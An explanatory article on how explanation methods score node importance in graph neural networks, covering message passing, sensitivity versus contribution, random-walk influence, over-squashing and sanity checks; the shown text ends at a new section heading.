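# Node-importance explanations of graph neural networks: how they locate influential nodes and how far they can be trusted

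## Graph neural networks and what "influential node" can mean

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of them. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a social platform (users and friendships) or a power grid (substations and lines). In machine learning, each node also has features, a short list of numbers that describes it, such as an atom's element and charge or the age of a user's account. A graph neural network (GNN) takes such a graph as input and computes a representation of each node, also a list of numbers, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve areas of use, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

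Like most neural networks, a GNN makes predictions without giving reasons. A bank may learn that an account looks fraudulent but not which of the account's hundred counterparties led to that prediction. Explanation methods try to show this by scoring each node's importance to a single prediction. How far to trust a score depends on what it measures, and researchers use "influential" for at least three different properties of a node. A well-connected node can rank first on one of these properties and last on another.

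### Message passing

Nearly every GNN builds its representations by message passing, a repeated step in which each node combines information from its neighbours and updates itself. Write $h_v^{(l)}$ for the representation of node $v$ after $l$ layers, starting from the node's features, so that $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. In Bahi's notation, one layer does the following for every node:

$$m_{u \to v}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\left(h_u^{(l)},\, h_v^{(l)},\, e_{uv}\right)$$

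$$m_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\left(\{\, m_{u \to v}^{(l)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \,\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(l)},\, m_v^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ stands for any features of the edge itself. All nodes share the same three functions, so one trained model runs on graphs of any size. AGGREGATE has to give the same result whatever order the neighbours come in, because a graph's nodes have no inherent order. Most models therefore use a sum, a mean or a maximum. A sum reflects how many neighbours there are, a mean loses the count, and a maximum keeps only the largest value.

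Each layer carries information one step along the edges. After two layers a node's representation also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after $L$ layers it depends on everything within $L$ steps, which is called the node's receptive field. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the first explanation methods made for GNNs, starts from the fact that the nodes and edges in the receptive field, together with their features, fully determine the prediction at a node, so an explanation needs to consider only those nodes, edges and features. A node outside the receptive field cannot have affected the prediction, however much it matters in the real world.

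In node classification, the model assigns a label to each node, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Graph classification needs a readout, a function that turns all the node representations into one prediction. The readout must also ignore node order, so it is usually another sum, mean or maximum. It gives every node in the graph some path to the output.

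A post-hoc explainer takes a trained GNN, an input graph and a prediction, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. GNNExplainer returns a small subgraph and a small subset of the node features. Other methods score every edge, and He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, study such explanations for individual predictions. Edge scores need a further step to identify influential nodes. For example, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) selects the nodes at either end of the highest-scoring edges. A node can therefore be included in an explanation because of an edge it belongs to, whatever its own features are.

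### A network that counts votes

A very small GNN makes the distinctions easier to see. It predicts "red" for a node if the node's red neighbours outnumber its blue ones. Give every red node the feature $+1$, every blue node $-1$ and every grey node $0$, and let the network have a single layer that adds up the neighbours:

$$f(v) = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} x_u$$

The prediction is "red" when $f(v)$ is above zero. The target node here has three red neighbours, one blue and two grey, so its output is $3 - 1 = 2$ and the network predicts red. In terms of the general recipe, MSG copies the neighbour's feature, AGGREGATE adds, and UPDATE discards the target's own state and keeps the sum. The target's own colour never enters the calculation. (A maximum would be no good for this job, since one red neighbour would outweigh any number of blue ones.)

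He and Mishne analyse networks of this form, which are linear and use a sum as the aggregator. With one layer, the output is a sum of one term per neighbour, each a weight times a feature, and in the voting network every weight is 1. One can therefore compare any node score with the neighbour's exact contribution, which is possible for few trained models.

### Network influence, sensitivity and contribution

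Network science had a concept of influence long before GNNs existed. In this sense, a node is influential if it spreads effects through the real network, such as a rumour, a disease or a power failure. The measures that take the least computation are centralities, which are numbers computed from the pattern of edges. Degree is a node's number of edges, closeness reflects how short the paths from it to all other nodes are, and betweenness counts how many shortest paths between other nodes run through it. These measures can rank nodes differently. *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (Kitsak et al., 2010) showed that the best spreaders can be neither the best-connected nodes nor those with the highest betweenness. The most efficient spreaders were in the network's core, the part that remains after weakly connected nodes are removed layer by layer.

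A more direct measure of influence is how far a simulated epidemic spreads from a node. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, one node starts infected. Infected nodes pass the infection to each neighbour with some probability and later recover permanently. The starting node's influence is the average share of the network that the epidemic reaches. Centralities and simulated epidemics both use only the graph, not a trained model, so neither can show what a model did.

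The sensitivity of a model to a node is the rate at which the model's output changes when the node's features change slightly, which is the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_u$. In the voting network this derivative is 1 for each of the six neighbours, including the grey ones, because nudging a grey neighbour towards red raises the total as much as nudging any other neighbour. The derivative is 0 for every other node.

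A node's contribution is how much it added to this particular output compared with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. With grey as the baseline, each red neighbour contributes $+1$, the blue neighbour $-1$ and each grey neighbour 0. The contributions add up to 2, which is the output minus the output for an all-grey neighbourhood. Changing the baseline can turn the grey neighbours from irrelevant to mildly supportive, even though the model and the graph stay the same. Against an all-blue neighbourhood, whose output is $-6$, each red neighbour contributes 2, each grey neighbour 1 and the blue neighbour 0, for a total of 8.

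In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction, calling sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution. In their non-graph example, a model predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. Somebody deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, and the slope for $x_2$ is almost ten times larger. But if the person has already put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the predicted 115,000 and the second for only 10,000. This reverses the ranking, though neither ranking is wrong. Ancona and colleagues argue that an explanation should usually report contribution, while sensitivity suits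 questions about how to change the output. That seems right for a bank that wants to know why an account looked fraudulent, but less obviously so for the account's owner, who may want to know what would clear it.

Sensitivity and contribution can also differ when the model is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the slope is zero, so the gradient alone assigns the input no contribution, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. The voting network would behave the same way if it capped its output at 1. Its total of 2 is well above that cap, so all six sensitivities would be zero, although the red neighbours would still be the reason for the prediction.

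### A hub that ranks first and last

Now make one of the two grey neighbours a hub. It has 62 edges, one to the target and 61 to nodes elsewhere, while the target's other five neighbours connect to nothing but the target. By degree the hub comes first in the whole graph. An SIR epidemic in which each infected node gets one chance to infect its neighbours also reaches more nodes, on average, from the hub than from anywhere else, at any infection probability between 0 and 1. (The measure that Kitsak and colleagues favour would not separate it from the rest, because this graph has no loops and so no core.)

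In the plain voting network, however, the hub's sensitivity is 1, the same as every other neighbour's, and its contribution against the grey baseline is 0. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Bahi describes as the field's most widely used architecture, the hub's sensitivity is lower than that of a neighbour with a single edge. A GCN also sums the neighbours' messages, but it first divides each one by $\sqrt{(d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of sender and receiver. With the weights kept at 1 and the nonlinearity left out, a neighbour with a single edge has a sensitivity of $1/\sqrt{2 \times 7}$, about 0.27, while the hub has a sensitivity of $1/\sqrt{63 \times 7} = 1/21$, about 0.05.

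| Neighbour of the target | Edges | Sensitivity, plain sum | Sensitivity, GCN weighting | Contribution, plain sum, grey baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each red node | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | +1 |
| Blue node | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Ordinary grey node | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Grey hub | 62 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

So the hub ranks first by degree, last by sensitivity under the GCN weighting, and tied for last by the size of its contribution. The 61 nodes on its far side score zero because a one-layer network cannot reach them.

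A second layer changes the hub's role again. Suppose the voting network sums over neighbours twice and the target itself is grey. The five ordinary neighbours have only the target's colour to pass on, so their own votes no longer count, and the output is the sum of the 61 colours on the hub's far side. All of these votes pass through the hub, but the hub's own colour has no effect on the output. The hub is a route, a node that other nodes' messages pass through, but not a source, a node whose own features reach the output. A score computed from the hub's features alone would be zero, even though deleting the hub would wipe out the prediction. In deeper networks, how many messages a node carries depends largely on how many walks along the edges pass through it.

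Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, found a similar reversal in real data. They trained a three-layer GNN to tell tumours from normal tissue in 1,222 breast samples, with proteins as nodes, known protein associations as edges and gene activity as the feature. They then examined four hub genes with an established role in breast cancer, whose neighbourhoods ranged from 775 proteins (BRCA1) to 2,056 (TP53). Saliency, which measures sensitivity, gave ESR1 a score of 0.040 and TP53 a score of 0.035, each more than ten times the average in its neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients, which measures contribution, gave all four genes a score of 0, while their direct neighbours averaged between 0.043 and 0.093.

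Higgins and colleagues compare this pattern to the eye of a storm and take it as a sign that the useful signal lies around a hub more than in it. They may be right, but they do not explain the exact zeros, which are odd. The scores are averages of absolute values over many samples, so barring rounding, an average of 0 requires a score of 0 in every sample. Gene activity that never left the baseline would produce that, and so would a missing value filled in with a zero. The case is good evidence that the choice of score can move a hub from the top of its neighbourhood to the bottom, but much weaker evidence about the biology of the four genes.

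### Models that predict which nodes are influential

The confusion is worst when the model's own task is to find influential nodes. Many studies train GNNs to do this, and according to the survey *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025), the training labels come from simulated epidemics and traditional centralities. The aim is to find the people who would spread a message fastest, or the components whose failure would bring down a system.

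Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A graph neural network based on feature network for identifying influential nodes*, present a typical example called FNGCN. They used six real networks with between 1,858 and 23,133 nodes, including friendships on a website, protein interactions and co-authorships in physics. They simulated 1,000 SIR epidemics from every node and labelled the 5% of nodes with the widest average spread "influential". To reduce class imbalance, they sampled only two other nodes for each influential one. As features they used local centralities that are quick to compute, leaving out those that ranked nodes in nearly the same order as another. They trained one GCN with 3 hidden layers and another with 64.

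The two GNNs' accuracy ranged from 0.936 to 0.981. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that passes no messages, reached 0.926 to 0.972 and matched or beat at least one of the GNNs on two of the networks. The GNNs' small lead is somewhat suspect because Hu and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate accuracy. Still, both kinds of model plainly capture most of what counts as influence in the simulations. A similar set-up is still in use. *CSBA-Net* (2026) also uses 1,000 simulated epidemics per node as its ground truth, but it predicts the score itself instead of a yes or no, and it trains on one artificial network of 1,000 nodes before ranking nodes in real ones.

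When FNGCN labels a physicist in the co-authorship network "influential", it predicts that an epidemic starting with that physicist would spread widely. The label does not show which nodes influenced the prediction. With three hidden layers, the model draws on the features of everyone within three co-authorship steps, and the node that contributed most to the "influential" label might be an obscure colleague whose own epidemics would not spread far. The voting network is the extreme case, because the target's own features play no part in its label. An explainer would have to compute each node's influence on the prediction separately, and the highest scores could easily go to nodes other than the physicist.

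Hu and colleagues tested the importance of features rather than nodes. They left out one centrality at a time and measured how far their model's performance fell. On three of the six networks, it fell most when they removed the "conductance of the egonet", which compares the number of edges leaving a node's immediate circle with the size of that circle. On the friendship network, it made hardly any difference which feature they removed. However, a GCN with one fewer input has to be trained separately and can learn to rely on the remaining features, so a small drop in performance does not show that the original model ignored the missing one.

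A model's high accuracy also doesn't reveal which features it relied on. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GNNs to distinguish kinds of random graph using features such as degree and clustering. The models classified the graphs perfectly, but GNNExplainer's feature importances varied with the architecture and even the random seed. Either equally accurate models used different features or the explainer was unstable, and the importances alone cannot show which.

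### Faithful, plausible, sufficient, necessary

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model used. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, describe this as "an accurate picture of the GNN's reasoning process". They also find that an explanation can do well on one existing measure of faithfulness and badly on another, so the measures are not interchangeable.

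An explanation is plausible to the degree that it matches what people expect, whether or not the model used it. The contrast with faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 work on language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it, along with their view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. GNN researchers often use "plausibility" more narrowly. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), it means agreement with a pattern that a dataset's makers marked as the right answer. A high score of this kind doesn't show that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

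An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if removing the explanation changes the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures the degree of each by how often the prediction changes after disturbing the rest of the graph (for sufficiency) or the explanation itself (for necessity).

If the explanation is one red neighbour in the voting network and we delete the other five, the output is 1 and the prediction is still red, so by this test a single node is sufficient. It is not necessary, because without it the output is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the prediction is still red. Any two red neighbours together are necessary, since removing them leaves a tie. All three red neighbours are sufficient if we delete the rest, but not if we paint the rest blue, because the vote then ties at three all. Whether an explanation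 is sufficient therefore depends on which nodes it contains and on which changes to the rest of the graph are allowed.

In practice, researchers delete or scramble nodes and record how much the predicted probability changes. These measures are called fidelity. Deletion causes no problem in the voting network, where a missing neighbour and a grey one both add zero. But when a GNN trained only on whole molecules is given one with half its atoms missing, its output may reflect how unusual the input is as much as how important the missing atoms are. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* therefore uses fidelity scores only to compare explainers tested with the same deletions.

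## How message passing concentrates influence on some nodes

The hub in the two-layer voting network passed on 61 votes and added none of its own. In a trained GNN, too, the pattern of edges strongly affects how much each node can influence a prediction, regardless of what the model has learned. A high node score may therefore reflect the node's position in the graph more than what the model learned about it.

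Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, define the influence of node $u$ on node $v$ as the size of the derivative of $v$'s final representation with respect to $u$'s features. Both are lists of numbers, so the derivative is a matrix, called the Jacobian, and they add up the absolute values of its entries:

$$I(v,u) = \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial h_{v,i}^{(L)}}{\partial x_{u,j}} \right|$$

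Dividing by the total over all nodes gives $u$'s share of the influence on $v$. This measure extends sensitivity from single numbers to lists of numbers, and saliency methods use the same derivative to score nodes.

### Influence as a sum over walks

Consider a GCN that averages. In each layer, a node averages its neighbours' representations together with its own, as if it had an edge to itself (a self-loop). It multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights $W_l$ and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

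$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_l \, \frac{1}{\tilde d_v} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} h_z^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one for the self-loop. Applying the chain rule through all $L$ layers gives one term for every walk of $L$ steps from $v$ to $u$:

$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{p:\, v \to u} \; \prod_{l=L}^{1} \frac{1}{\tilde d_{p_l}} \, D_{p_l}^{(l)} \, W_l$$

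A walk $p$ is a sequence of nodes $p_L = v, p_{L-1}, \dots, p_0 = u$ in which each step moves to a neighbour or stays at the same node. The diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 on its diagonal for each ReLU that passes its input through and a 0 for each that doesn't.

Xu and colleagues then split each term into paths through the network's individual units. They assume that every path has the same probability $\rho$ of being active, meaning that no ReLU along it returned zero. The average derivative becomes

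$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u}\right] = \rho \; W_L \cdots W_1 \sum_{p:\, v \to u} \; \prod_{l=L}^{1} \frac{1}{\tilde d_{p_l}}$$

The sum on the right is the probability that a random walker who starts at $v$, and at each step picks a neighbour or the current node with equal chance, is at $u$ after $L$ steps. Everything in front of the sum is the same for every $u$, so it cancels when influence becomes a share. In expectation, then, $u$'s share of the influence on $v$ is the random-walk probability. (Strictly, the proof averages the derivative first and takes its size afterwards, which is not quite the average size.)

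The assumption about the ReLUs removes much of what an explanation is supposed to find. All nodes share the same weight matrices, so the weights alone can't favour one node over another. In a linear GCN, which has no ReLUs, the shares of influence match the random walk exactly, regardless of training. A trained GCN with ReLUs can depart from the random walk only through which ReLUs the features activate, and the assumption averages out those differences. Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of influence in GCNs trained on Cora, a citation network, with heat maps of random walks. The two look much alike at two, four and six layers, but they were compared only by eye.

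The usual GCN weighting, which divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, changes the result slightly. A walk's weight is the product of $1/\tilde d$ over its intermediate nodes, multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$ for its two ends.

### Sources and routes in a small graph

Suppose a target node $v$ has two neighbours, $a$ and $h$. Node $a$ has no other neighbours, while $h$ has nine more, each connected only to $h$. The network has two layers and self-loops.

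With mean aggregation, a walker at $v$ stays there or moves to $a$ or $h$, each with probability 1/3. From $h$ there are 11 options: $v$, $h$ itself and the nine leaves. The walk ends at $h$ if the walker waits at $v$ and then moves to $h$, or moves to $h$ and stays:

$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{11} = \frac{14}{99} \approx 0.14$$

So $h$ accounts for 14% of the influence on $v$, $a$ for 28%, and $v$ itself for 31%. The leaves account for the remaining 27%, or 3% each. Node $a$, which has a single edge, has about twice the influence of $h$.

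But $h$ is also the only route from the leaves to $v$. One third of the walk weight reaches $h$ on the first step and another ninth on the second, so 44% of the weight passes through or ends at $h$. With sum aggregation, every walk counts equally, and 12 of the 16 two-step walks from $v$ pass through or end at $h$, including 2 that end there.

| Aggregation | Influence with $h$ as source | Walk weight that touches $h$ |
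|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 44% |
| GCN weighting | 7% | 41% |
| Sum | 2 of 16 walks | 12 of 16 walks |

Different explanation methods resemble different columns. A score computed from $h$'s features measures only $h$'s influence as a source, while deleting $h$ also cuts every route through it. The hub in the voting network could therefore have a feature-based score of zero even though deleting it would wipe out the prediction. Two explainers can disagree this much and both be correct, because they measure different things.

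Under mean aggregation, deleting $h$ also makes $v$ average over two nodes instead of three, which raises the influence of $a$ from 28% to 50%. The change in the output then combines the loss of $h$'s features, the loss of the leaves' messages and the amplification of $a$. With a plain sum, the four remaining walks keep their old weights, so a deletion score is easier to interpret.

### Readouts, maxima and attention

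In graph classification every node is a target, because the readout combines all of them. If the readout is a mean, a node's influence on the prediction is its average influence over all targets. In the small graph, this averaging raises $h$'s share from 14% to 28%, while the average share for the 12 nodes is 8%. The share is high because nine of the nodes are leaves, and about 30% of the influence on each leaf comes from $h$.

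This is also consistent with the earlier finding that GCN weighting gives a hub a low sensitivity, because a hub has little influence on any one neighbour but has many neighbours. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) adds up a node's influence over all the labelled nodes in a GCN's training set, again using random-walk paths, and finds that the total grows with degree. High-degree nodes therefore have more effect on the model during training, and its errors are then spread unevenly across nodes of different degree.

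For each entry in the representations, a max readout keeps only the largest value across the nodes, so all the influence on that entry comes through the node that supplied it. The share of the influence that belongs to $h$ is 14% if that node is $v$, 30% if it is a leaf, and 45% if it is $h$ itself. A tiny change in the features can change which node supplies the maximum, and the scores of many other nodes will then jump.

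Attention replaces the equal weights of an average with weights that the network computes from the representations of the two nodes. Xu and colleagues note that the influence then resembles a biased random walk, in which the walker prefers some edges. Imagine that $v$ gives $h$ a weight of 0.8, and itself and $a$ 0.1 each, while $h$ still averages evenly. The walk weight that touches $h$ doubles to 88%, but its share as a source barely moves, from 14% to 15%. A large attention weight on $h$ is thus mostly a sign that $v$ listens to what $h$ relays. (The calculation holds the attention weights fixed. In a real model a change in $h$'s features also changes the weights, which adds another term to the derivative.)

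### Over-squashing and bottleneck nodes

Random-walk shares add up to one, so as the receptive field grows, the typical node's share must shrink. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named the resulting problem over-squashing. The number of nodes in a receptive field can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but each representation keeps the same length, so some information is lost. Over-squashing differs from under-reaching, where the network has too few layers for a distant node's messages to arrive.

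Alon and Yahav tested this on binary trees in which each leaf holds a letter and a number. The root also holds a number, and the network has to output the letter of the leaf whose number matches. The matching changes from tree to tree, so information from every leaf has to reach the root. They gave the network one layer more than the depth of the tree and measured accuracy on the training data, which a network with enough capacity should fit. At depth 4, a GCN reached only 70%. Attention networks reached 100%, probably because attention can filter out one of the root's two branches at the last step, so that only half the leaves have to be compressed. At depth 5, every architecture they tried failed to fit the data.

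Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, put a limit on how sensitive a node can be to a distant one. If $u$ is exactly $r+1$ steps from $v$, then

$$\left| \frac{\partial h_v^{(r+1)}}{\partial x_u} \right| \le (\alpha\beta)^{r+1} \left(\hat A^{\,r+1}\right)_{vu}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bound the slopes of the update and message functions, and $\hat A$ is the matrix of GCN edge weights. The last factor is the total weight of the walks from $v$ to $u$, the same quantity as in the random-walk result. It needs no assumption about ReLUs, but it is only an upper limit, and the true sensitivity may be far smaller. In a binary tree, each extra step divides the limit by three in their calculation, or by four once the self-loops of the nodes in between count towards their degrees.

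Bottlenecks can also limit influence, even between nearby nodes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of a barbell graph, two dense clusters joined by a few edges. Nodes on opposite sides may be only a few steps apart, but all messages between the clusters have to cross those few edges. Topping and colleagues identify such edges with a measure of curvature, which is high for an edge whose two ends share neighbours and approaches −2 for an edge that joins two otherwise separate, well-connected nodes. They prove that an edge with curvature close to −2 leaves many node pairs two steps apart with little influence on each other. In the small graph, the edge between $v$ and $h$ is the only one with negative curvature, at −0.8.

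The usual remedy is rewiring, which adds edges to shorten the paths but can create new hubs. *Revisiting Over-smoothing and Over-squashing Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2022) points out that when many edges meet at a few nodes, those nodes become bottlenecks themselves. An explainer applied to a rewired model may then give high scores to nodes that matter only because of the added edges.

Deleting the node at a bottleneck can change the prediction a lot, because all information from the nodes behind it passes through it. The nodes behind it have low sensitivities, even if one of them holds the information that should determine the prediction. Those low scores may be faithful, because the model does respond weakly to these nodes, but they would mislead a chemist who took them to mean that the far end of a molecule has no effect on its toxicity. Alon and Yahav suspect that models in this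 position fit short-range patterns in the training data instead. If so, the high scores near the target would be accurate about the model but uninformative about the chemistry.

### Over-smoothing

Over-smoothing is the tendency of node representations to become alike as layers are added. The random walk shows how this affects influence. On a connected graph with self-loops, the starting node matters less as the walk gets longer, and the probability of ending at a node approaches that node's share of the total degree. In the small graph, the share of $h$ as a source is 33% with one layer and 14% with two, and with many layers it approaches 32%, whichever node is the target. In a very deep averaging network, influence scores would therefore be close to a ranking by degree and would explain almost nothing about the particular prediction.

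How fast this happens varies within a graph. Xu and colleagues describe a social network in which a walk from the densely connected core soon reaches almost every node, while one from the sparse outskirts stays local for about five steps before it enters the core and spreads. Two users of the same model can therefore get explanations of very different breadth because of their positions in the network. Residual connections, which add a node's previous representation at each layer, slow the spread. Xu and colleagues found that influence then resembles a lazy random walk, which is more likely to stay at its current node. According to Lee, attention also slows the spread but can't prevent it, because the function that normalises attention weights never returns exactly zero.

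### How much over-squashing matters in practice

*On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues, 2025) traces both problems to vanishing gradients, long known in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. When each layer shrinks small changes a little, many layers shrink them to almost nothing. The paper shows that the squared factors by which a linear GCN layer stretches or shrinks a change are $\lambda_i^2 \mu_j$, where the $\mu_j$ come from the trained weights and the $\lambda_i$ come from the normalised edges. The $\lambda_i$ never exceed 1 in size, so the edges cannot enlarge a change. If every layer shrinks its input by at least a fixed proportion, all representations converge to zero, which is an extreme form of over-smoothing. The limit on sensitivity to a distant node has two factors, one for the model and one for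 the topology, and most remedies address only the topology.

Their remedy adds a memory term that carries each node's representation forward almost unchanged. The memory term alone cut a GCN's squared error more than a thousandfold in predicting a graph's diameter, which requires distant information. The results on real peptides are more mixed. A GCN predicted peptide function with an average precision of 60.9. Letting nodes also receive messages from several steps away lowered this to 57.8, while the full model, with the memory term and larger representations, reached 72.1. In predicting structural properties, most of the gain came from the longer-range messages, and the error was lowest without the setting that keeps gradients from vanishing.

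Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, doubt that either phenomenon matters much on the tasks researchers commonly use. They trained networks of 2 to 64 layers on seven node-classification datasets. On Cora, a plain GCN fell from 77.1% accuracy with 2 layers to 31.9% with 16, while GCNII, a variant designed to avoid over-smoothing, scored 76.3% with both 2 and 64 layers. They suspect that deeper networks mostly take in irrelevant nodes. Rewiring brought no consistent gain either, and across ten datasets they found no reliable link between relieving bottlenecks and accuracy. However, one rewiring method raised the best accuracy on a protein dataset from 66.5% to 72.9%, and GCNII gained eight points between 2 and 4 layers on the Roman-Empire dataset.

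The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Alon and Yahav had already set aside citation networks as short-range problems, and Kormann and colleagues' evidence comes largely from such datasets. The papers overlap on peptide function, where they agree in part. None of the three rewiring methods in the 2026 paper helped there, just as longer-range messages alone did not help Arroyo and colleagues' GCN. A reasonable reading is that over-squashing is real, but many popular datasets don't expose it and shortening paths is often not enough to fix it.

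For node scores, this dispute affects how to interpret a low score for a node far from the target. The score accurately reflects the node's importance to both the model's prediction and the true label if the label depends only on nearby nodes, but it may be accurate only for the prediction if the label depends on distant ones. Kormann and colleagues also object to using the Jacobian as a diagnostic because it mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the graph. The same objection applies to any node score based on the Jacobian.

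### Separating the wiring from what the model learned

Part of a node's score comes from the graph's edges and would be there even if the model had learned nothing. This part reflects a real effect, since messages travel along the edges and a node with many routes through it does affect the output, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to rely on that node. In the small graph with mean aggregation, an explainer based on deletion might assign $h$ about 44% of the importance, which is roughly the share expected from the edges alone. A share of 90% would suggest that the features or the training had added something.

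One control is to compare an explainer's node scores with random-walk weights. For feature-based scores, the relevant weight is the probability that an $L$-step walk from the target ends at the node, using the model's own edge weights. For deletion-based scores, it is the weight of all walks that touch the node, which equals the total weight minus the weight of walks that avoid it. For graph classification, the weight is averaged over all targets. If the explainer's ranking closely follows the walk ranking, the explanation adds little to what was already clear from the graph.

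The other control applies the same explainer to untrained networks with the same architecture and several different sets of random weights. This baseline also captures the effect of the node features and any biases of the explainer. The idea comes from work on image models, where *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) argued that an explanation must change when the model's weights change if it is to be useful for debugging. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) applied the check to graphs and described passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

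*Zorro* (2021) tested explainers on artificial graphs where the correct explanation was a small house-shaped motif. Gradient-based methods were the best, or nearly the best, at finding the motif even when the GCN was untrained, so their success can't have come from anything the network had learned. The most likely reason is that the nodes of a house lie close together, so short walks from one of them tend to stay inside the house. An explainer can therefore score well on this kind of test from the graph's structure alone.

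*GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports a better outcome for GNNs that model weather and other earth systems. It randomised all the weights, using five seeds, and compared the trained and random models' explanations for the same targets, including a forecast of Hurricane Laura. Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient both did fairly well. The result held for 50 random targets and for the 50 with the largest prediction errors. Perhaps the physical measurements at each node vary enough to outweigh the influence of the graph's edges, whereas the house motif was defined only by its edges.

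However, some similarity between the explanations of trained and random models doesn't prove that an explainer is faulty. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising only an image model's upper layers leaves some of its internal activity almost unchanged, so a good explanation should stay partly the same. It also shows that an explainer can pass the test by producing noisy explanations, because noise differs between the two models anyway. Randomising every layer of a GNN avoids the first problem but leaves the graph's edges in place, so the untrained model's scores are more useful as a baseline than as a pass-or-fail threshold.

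A simpler control uses degree in place of walks. Higgins and colleagues applied it to their breast cancer model. They gave each gene a hub score, which is high when importance peaks among the gene's near neighbours and then declines with distance. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between hub score and degree was 0.72, although a straight-line fit on the logarithm of degree explained only 20% of the variation in the scores. They then combined several explainers into a consensus score and concluded that this greatly reduced the bias, because degree explained only 2% of its variation. But the tuned consensus score had a rank correlation with degree of 0.79, higher than before. The score is meant to rank genes, so the rank correlation seems more relevant, and it suggests that the bias was not reduced. When they subtracted the fitted effect of degree, TP53 stayed fifth in the consensus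 ranking, while BRCA1 fell from 900th to 2,037th under Integrated Gradients. A straight-line correction can leave much of a curved relationship in place, so even TP53's stable rank is weaker evidence than it appears. Higgins and colleagues call for controls that compare hubs with other genes of the same degree.

Comparisons with random-walk weight itself seem to be rarer. *ExPath* (2025), which looks for pathways in biological networks, includes personalised PageRank among its baselines. Personalised PageRank is a random walk that keeps jumping back to chosen starting nodes and ignores node features. It is close to the right comparison, but its walks don't have a fixed length set by the number of GNN layers.

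Most evaluations use a weaker baseline. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight explainers on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations. One of its measures is how often the output falls faster when edges are removed in the explainer's ranked order than in a random order. Several widely used methods did badly even on this measure. Yet a method can beat a random order without any information about the model's training. For example, in the small graph with sum aggregation, ranking edges by the number of walks that use them puts the edge between $v$ and $h$ first, and removing it cuts 12 of the 16 walks.

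## Node scores from gradients

The method of scoring nodes that needs the least computation uses backpropagation, the same procedure that trained the network. Backpropagation computes derivatives of the output by working backwards one layer at a time. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, while an explainer keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivatives with respect to the node features. One forward pass and one backward pass give these derivatives for every node. Plain gradients often outperform more sophisticated explainers, as He and Mishne point out.

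### From a list of derivatives to one number

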